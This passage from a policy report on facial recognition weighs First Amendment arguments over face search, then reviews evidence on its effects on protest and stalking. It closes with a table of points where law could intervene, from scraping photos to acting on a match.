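Some lawyers go further and argue that restrictions on searching violate free speech. They say that anyone may look at a public photograph and compare it with another from memory, and that software only does this faster. In their view, a law against the comparison would stop people from learning and sharing facts that they could lawfully work out by hand. The lawyer Clayton Kozinski, in an essay in FIRE's *First Amendment News 311*, compares Clearview's measuring of public photographs to the ACLU's recording of police officers in public, since both gather information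 from public sources for a useful purpose. The law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer joined a brief making a similar argument in the ACLU's case against Clearview. The brief did not persuade the judge, as Volokh conceded on Reason.

A law that made every search for a stranger a crime would have covered the volunteers who identified Capitol rioters and the journalists who found Daniela Klette.

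The ACLU's Eidelman answers that taking a faceprint is conduct, and that a plan to publish the results does not protect it, just as a plan to publish stolen documents does not protect a burglary. The comparison doesn't address Kozinski's point that the photographs are public, since a burglar takes something private. EFF is more careful, accepting that the First Amendment gives faceprinting some protection, but it thinks a consent law like BIPA can still satisfy the First Amendment.

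In May 2025, however, a California appeals court held that creating a face database and selling it to police was not protected under a state law against lawsuits that aim to silence people. Bloomberg Law reports that the court considered Clearview's interest commercial. The ruling was unpublished and concerned only that state law, so it does not settle the constitutional question. Tech Policy Press' *The First Amendment Should Protect Us from Facial Recognition Technologies* points out that Clearview's claim is broad, since the company treats everything from scraping to selling the app as expression. If courts accepted that argument, many other AI companies could use the same defence against regulation.

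Judges will probably be more willing to uphold limits on a company that makes billions of faceprints for sale than a law that punishes someone for looking up a stranger. American courts are less receptive to people who sue because surveillance has frightened them into silence. *First Amendment Limitations on Public Disclosure of Protest Surveillance* discusses *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), in which the Supreme Court decided that a "subjective chill" was not enough to let people sue over the army's monitoring of protest.

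### Evidence on protest and public life

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examined whether face recognition reduces protest in China, using records of 9,267 episodes of unrest and nearly 3 million government contracts. It first found that police bought more face recognition after unrest. A rise of one standard deviation in local unrest increased purchases by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

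The effect of face recognition on later protests was hard to measure because places with more unrest buy more of the software, so a simple comparison could make it look as if the software caused protest. The researchers used the weather, which makes unrest more or less likely but does not depend on what the police have bought. Weather that favours protest led to less unrest in areas that had already bought more face recognition for their police than in other areas. AI bought by other parts of government had no such effect, which makes it less likely that the difference arose only because richer or more modern cities were calmer. The researchers do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

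*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, used software to find cameras in 8.2 million street pictures from 577,637 locations, and compared them with 136,330 protests and with cities' purchases of face recognition. Cities with more face recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras alone made no reliable difference to the total number of protests in a city. They reduced protests only within about 200 metres, and some of those protests may have moved slightly further away.

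The paper's explanation is that face recognition lets the police find organisers before a protest grows. If so, it can suppress protest without making ordinary people more afraid. But the city-level result is an association, and cities that buy the software may also police protest more harshly in other ways.

There is much less evidence from democracies. Storbeck, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) note that research on how surveillance technology affects activists is limited. In a 2019 survey of about 1,000 people for the London Policing Ethics Panel, 38% of those aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events with live face recognition. People often don't do what they say they will in surveys, so the true effect is probably smaller. In the Home Office survey, 23% chose feeling safer as a benefit of police use, while only 6% chose feeling less safe as a concern.

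Experiments on other kinds of surveillance support the idea that being watched makes people hold back. Festic, Buchi and colleagues found in a representative sample that people censored themselves because they were being watched through their data. Karpa (2025) reminded a random subset of 5,025 people in Kazakhstan about government surveillance before asking them questions. The reminder reduced answers to sensitive questions by about three percentage points, while a promise of privacy had no effect. An on-screen reminder is much less threatening than a police van that scans faces, but answering a survey is also much easier than joining a march. Neither experiment can show how many people face scanners deter from marching.

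### Evidence on stalking and its victims

The US Bureau of Justice Statistics estimated that 3.4 million Americans aged 16 or over were stalked in 2019. About 80% of them were stalked with technology, such as unwanted messages, social media monitoring or location tracking, and only 29% of all victims reported it to the police. The survey did not measure face search, but at that reporting rate, police who enforce a law only when victims complain will miss most stalkers.

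For *Brokering Safety* (2026), Sharma, Kadri and Adler interviewed a woman they call Ella, whose former partner had stalked her, at least once with a weapon. The police and courts did not protect her adequately. She stopped using the internet, changed her name and career, and moved, but he could still find her through data brokers, companies that sell people's addresses and other details. A ban on face recognition would not have hidden her, though face search would make her position worse, because it could connect her new name to an old photograph. *Brokering Safety* proposes that victims should be able to make one request that every broker has to honour permanently.

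POGO's *Face Recognition in the Hands of Stalkers, Harassers, and Vigilantes* describes two cases from 2019 with very different offenders. A programmer in China claimed to have catalogued 100,000 women from adult websites by face, so that men could check whether their girlfriends were among them. He reportedly shut the project down after a public outcry. In Sri Lanka, the authorities put an American student on a public list of bombing suspects because of a false match, and she received many death threats.

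### Where the law can intervene

A face search has to pass through several stages before it hurts anyone, and the law can act at each of them.

| Stage | Possible rule | Whom it stops | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting photographs | Ban on bulk scraping | Companies that need billions of pictures | Governments with passport photos |
| Building the gallery | Consent for faceprints, limits on watchlists | Shops, police and companies with assets to lose | Companies out of reach, lone programmers |
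| Selling searches | Licences and selfie checks | Casual stalkers and men on forums | Police insiders, people with their own software |
| Making devices | No naming of strangers by glasses | Wearers who act on impulse | Anyone with a phone |
| Searching | Warrants, logs, penalties for private searches | Officers and employees with recorded accounts | Private users whom nobody suspects |
| Acting on the result | Stalking and doxxing laws, corroboration before arrest | Repeat stalkers, people who publish details, careless police | The man who visits once, secret tracking |

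Regulators can best intervene against stalkers without special skills at the point where searches are sold. They cannot investigate every user of a face search engine, but they can put pressure on the company that runs it. A selfie check would stop most of these stalkers before they learned a name, and prosecutors would not have to prove intent. The check would not have stopped the Chinese programmer, who built his own gallery and did not need to buy searches.

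Rules on devices are a useful addition because they keep a delay between seeing someone and learning who they are. A man who has to go home and upload a woman's picture to identify her may lose interest, and he cannot use her name to start a conversation when he first sees her.

Rules on searching work best inside organisations, where an employer can require a log and read it, but they also need a clear penalty. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police sergeant who looked up a number plate for money had not broken the federal computer crime law, because he was allowed to use the database. A face recognition law should make such searches a crime even for people with a valid password.

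Mass surveillance by a government requires a different choice, because the state already has the photographs and builds its own gallery, so it does not need to buy searches from a website. Punishing individual officers will not stop a programme that their superiors ordered. The law has to limit whose faces the police may store and require them to get permission from an independent court before they search.
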